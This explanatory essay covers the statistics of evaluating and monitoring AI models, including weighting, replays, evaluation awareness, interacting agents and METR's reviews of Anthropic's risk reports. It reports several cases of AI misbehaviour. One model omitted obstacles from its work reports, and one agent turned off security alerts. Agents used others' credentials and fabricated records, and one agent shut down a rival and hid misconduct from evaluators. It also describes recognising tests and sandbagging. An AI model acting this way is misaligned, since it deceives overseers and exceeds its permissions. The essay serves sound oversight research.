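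Suppose an old version of a chatbot answers a borderline question "yes" 20% of the time, and a new version would do so 60% of the time. Raters give "yes" 5 points and "no" 3 points. In 1,000 logged answers from the old version, each of the 200 yeses gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each of the 800 noes gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average is (600 × 5 + 400 × 3)/1,000 = 4.2, which is the average score the new version would receive, calculated without deploying it.

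For long texts the weights become unmanageable, because the ratios for all the tokens multiply. If the new version's probability is 1.1 times the old one's at each of 100 tokens, the text gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and its grade can dominate the average. Few texts are that extreme, since a version that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely. Suppose the old version chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step, while the new one favours one of them by 55% to 45%. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. The table shows roughly how many texts sampled directly from the new version would give the same precision as 10,000 logged ones:

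| Length of each text | Value of 10,000 logged texts |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 3,700 |
| 500 tokens | 69 |
| 1,000 tokens | Less than 1 |

If the new version favoured one token by 75% to 25%, 10,000 texts would be worth less than a single text, even at 100 tokens each. Some sampling settings also discard unlikely tokens, so the old version could never have written some texts that the new one might write, and no weight can correct for their absence. The earlier advice to change a predictor gradually applies here too, but for long texts the changes may have to be very small.

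When an AI judge supplies the grades, developers can avoid weighting by generating answers with the new version and having the judge grade them. Weighting matters mainly when the signal is available only from a deployed system, such as whether users return the following week.

Sampling also varies many features of an answer at once, so it does not isolate the one that influenced a grader. Suppose a chatbot's confident answers to a question are right 80% of the time and its hesitant ones 50% of the time. A judge who gives one point for each right answer would score the confident answers 0.3 points higher on average, even if tone had no effect on the verdict. To measure the effect of tone, the assessor has to change the tone while keeping the content fixed.

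Random variation in individual answers is even less useful for learning how a whole product responds to updates. Suppose developers tighten a chatbot's filter whenever the weekly flag rate rises. If the true rate is 1% and the chatbot gives a million answers a week, chance typically moves the weekly rate by only about 0.01 percentage points. Almost every change in the filter is then a response to something real, such as a new kind of request, which may also affect the following week's flags. The developers need external excitation in the filter itself, which they could get by tightening it for a random half of users or by tossing a coin to decide whether each change takes effect this week or next.

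### Rerunning a model and changing its internals

Developers can rerun a recorded task from the same point, which nobody can do with a patient or a market. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking conversations from real use, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and those recorded in the original session. Every model is tested on the same cases, so a change in users or tasks cannot explain a difference between models.

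But rerunning a new model on recorded data does not show how users or the market would have responded to it. The old model shaped the recorded conversations, which might have gone differently with the new one. Suppose the old model's mistakes made 20% of conversations difficult, whereas the new model would do this in only 5%. If the new model misbehaves in 8% of difficult conversations and 1% of others, the replay gives a misbehavior rate of 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.4%. In the new model's own conversations, the rate would be 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%. Similarly, if a trading assistant's advice moved a share price, a replay would use the price that followed the old advice.

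Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can also reveal that the environment is artificial. OpenAI was surprised to find that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what is being tested, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated how often these models ignore warnings. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models despite being poor estimates of the actual rates.

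Reruns do not remove the uncertainty about causal recall, which exists because nobody sees the same run with and without the cue. A developer could remove the cue and reuse the run's random numbers to observe both results, but the answer would depend on how the software turns random numbers into text. Suppose a model shows a behaviour 80% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, and a random number between 0 and 1 decides each run. One program produces the behaviour for numbers below 0.8 with the cue and below 0.2 without it, so the cue caused three-quarters of the behaviours that occurred with it. Another program also uses numbers below 0.8 with the cue, but uses numbers above 0.8 without it, so the cue caused all of them. Both programs produce the same frequencies, so choosing between them requires an assumption.

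Developers can also intervene on the reasoning itself. Fu and colleagues report that Lanham and colleagues (2023) shortened a model's written reasoning, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler, then measured the effect on the final answer. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the answer depends on the written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake.

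Changing a model's internal activity raises a similar problem because it may alter more than the intended state. Anthropic's suppression of features in Sonnet 4.5 may have done this. Hiding an answer from a human grader is a cleaner intervention when the grader can grade without seeing it.

### Updates and tests that the model recognises

An engineer can compare two thermostat settings because the room stays the same, but AI developers regularly replace the system they are studying. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A monitor's detection rate on the earlier model may therefore not apply to the later one.

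Developers can partly avoid this problem by keeping old versions of both the model and the monitor. Suppose the flag rate falls from 2% to 1% after a developer replaces both. The old monitor flags 1.6% of the new model's transcripts, and the new monitor flags 1.25% of the old model's. The new model gets 20% fewer flags from either monitor, and the new monitor raises about 38% fewer flags on either model. This comparison separates the effects of the two changes, but it doesn't show whether the new model misbehaves less or is harder to catch.

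Unlike a room, which cannot recognise an engineer's test signal, a language model may recognise an evaluator's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warns models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe. Models may also understand how they are monitored better than the researchers believe, which would weaken confidence that they cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring.

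People also react to experiments, so this difficulty is not unique to AI. It arises only if the system can distinguish experimental variation from ordinary variation. A model may easily detect a planted opportunity to cheat. But if a developer randomly chooses which finished transcripts a stronger monitor will read, the model cannot detect that choice while producing them. The same is true of chance differences between sampled answers in ordinary use.

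Serious failures are rare in ordinary use, which makes their rate hard to estimate. If a perfect monitor finds none in 10,000 independent tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If the monitor catches only half of the failures, that limit rises to about 6 in 10,000. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures by adapting the task after each attempt. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The searches show that such failures can happen, but not how often they occur in ordinary use, because the agents seek out conditions that produce them.

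A model can also disable part of the measurement. OpenAI disclosed that one agent turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. An assessor who saw only the number of alerts might have concluded that the agent was behaving well. Regular test alerts would have revealed that the alerts were off.

### Interacting copies and hidden states

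Many copies of a model may work in the same environment, so one copy's behaviour can affect another's score. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an Anthropic test in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and ratings, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Agents in the tests also hid their own undesirable behaviour from the evaluation and worsened other agents' ratings.

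Comparing agents within such a workspace can favor the wrong one. Suppose two agents would each earn a rating of 7 if they worked alone, but one lowers the other's rating by 2 points. The comparison gives 7 and 5, so the saboteur looks better. If the developer then deploys the saboteur everywhere and its copies sabotage each other, each copy in a pair scores 5.

AI systems also make this problem easier to solve, because developers can make identical copies of a digital workspace, which they couldn't do with an office. A developer could create 200 copies and randomly assign one version of the model to each. Comparing whole workspaces would reveal the damage, as long as the workspaces do not affect each other. This is harder to ensure when agents use the public internet or serve the same customers.

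A model's internal activity can be recorded in full, unlike a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient, but developers often do not know what that activity represents. A signal that seems to mean "this is a test" might instead mean "this request is suspicious". If so, adjusting for it would not remove the influence the assessor meant to remove.

More recordings may not resolve this if the measurements mix the underlying variables in unknown ways, as in Dadgostari and Nazemi's result. Interventions can help, but researchers still need evidence that each intervention changed the intended state and little else.

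### What more data or access would solve

Some of these difficulties would disappear with enough data, and others with better access. But each solution still relies on an assumption:

| Difficulty | What would help | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples of a rare failure | More data of the same kind | The failure rate stays stable while the data accumulate |
| The model and the monitor changed together | Access to the old versions of both | The stored transcripts resemble current use |
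| The monitor blocks every flagged action | Letting some actions continue in a sealed copy of the environment | The model behaves as it would in the real environment |
| Monthly scores combine several rounds of feedback | Dated logs of outputs, verdicts and updates | The logs contain every important common cause |
| The monitor may miss natural misbehaviour | Planting known examples and counting how many it catches | Natural examples are no harder to detect |
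| Every test contains a cue that real use lacks | More realistic tests can weaken the cue | Any remaining cue does not affect behaviour |

Blocked actions resemble the hospital patients whose treatment prevented a complication. OpenAI notes that blocking safeguards limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. Suppose a monitor blocks 100 actions, of which 40 would have caused harm. Counting every block as a prevented harm would overstate both the danger and the monitor's benefit, while counting only completed harms would miss both. Letting a random sample of the blocked actions continue in a sealed environment could show roughly how many would have caused harm, which recording more blocks would not.

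Monitoring is hardest when the behaviour depends on not being observed. An assessor can make tests more realistic or watch ordinary use more discreetly, but she cannot observe how a model behaves when nobody is observing it. She has to assume that the model responds only to observation it can detect, and that it cannot detect her method.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has examined how well monitoring and other evidence support conclusions about risk. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that broadly affects their behaviour.

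Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. On its own, each makes undiscovered misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

Combined evidence is weaker if the same problem could undermine several kinds of it. Suppose the odds of undiscovered misalignment start at 1 to 4, and each of two pieces of evidence would reduce them by a factor of four on its own. If the two are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If any misaligned model that passed the first check would also pass the second, the odds fall only to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Evaluation awareness could create this kind of dependence, because earlier models may have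 recognised their tests too. Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations.

Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

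Their reasoning shows how assessors can support a conclusion about risk without identifying a model's goals. A model can deliberately cause a catastrophe only if it is able to, so the probability that it does so cannot exceed the probability that it is able. If there is a 2% chance that a model is capable enough, the risk of it deliberately causing one is at most 2%, whatever its goals. If that chance rises to 50%, the limit is much less reassuring, and assessors need to know more about the model's goals or the safeguards. The limit also relies on capability tests, in which a misaligned model might deliberately underperform.

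The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring report is informative only if a more dangerous model would probably have led to a different report. Suppose Anthropic would report a low risk 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. The report would then raise a reader's probability that the risk is low from 90% to only about 92%.

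Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led the reviewers to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. An internal survey about the use of the model had too few respondents and its questions were not detailed enough, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative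 one. METR agreed partly because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

Greater access to evidence does not always resolve uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

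OpenAI has begun a similar experiment with outside access. It signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can receive saved versions of models from training, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it provides less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

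One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Training records provide direct evidence about the first claim, but how much an empty incident log supports the third depends heavily on the fourth. If models had made five independent attempts, monitors that catch 90% of attempts would almost certainly have flagged at least one, while monitors that catch 30% would have missed all five about 17% of the time. Apollo could estimate the detection rate by planting attempts in the logs, but it would still have to assume that a model's own attempts are no harder to detect than the planted ones.
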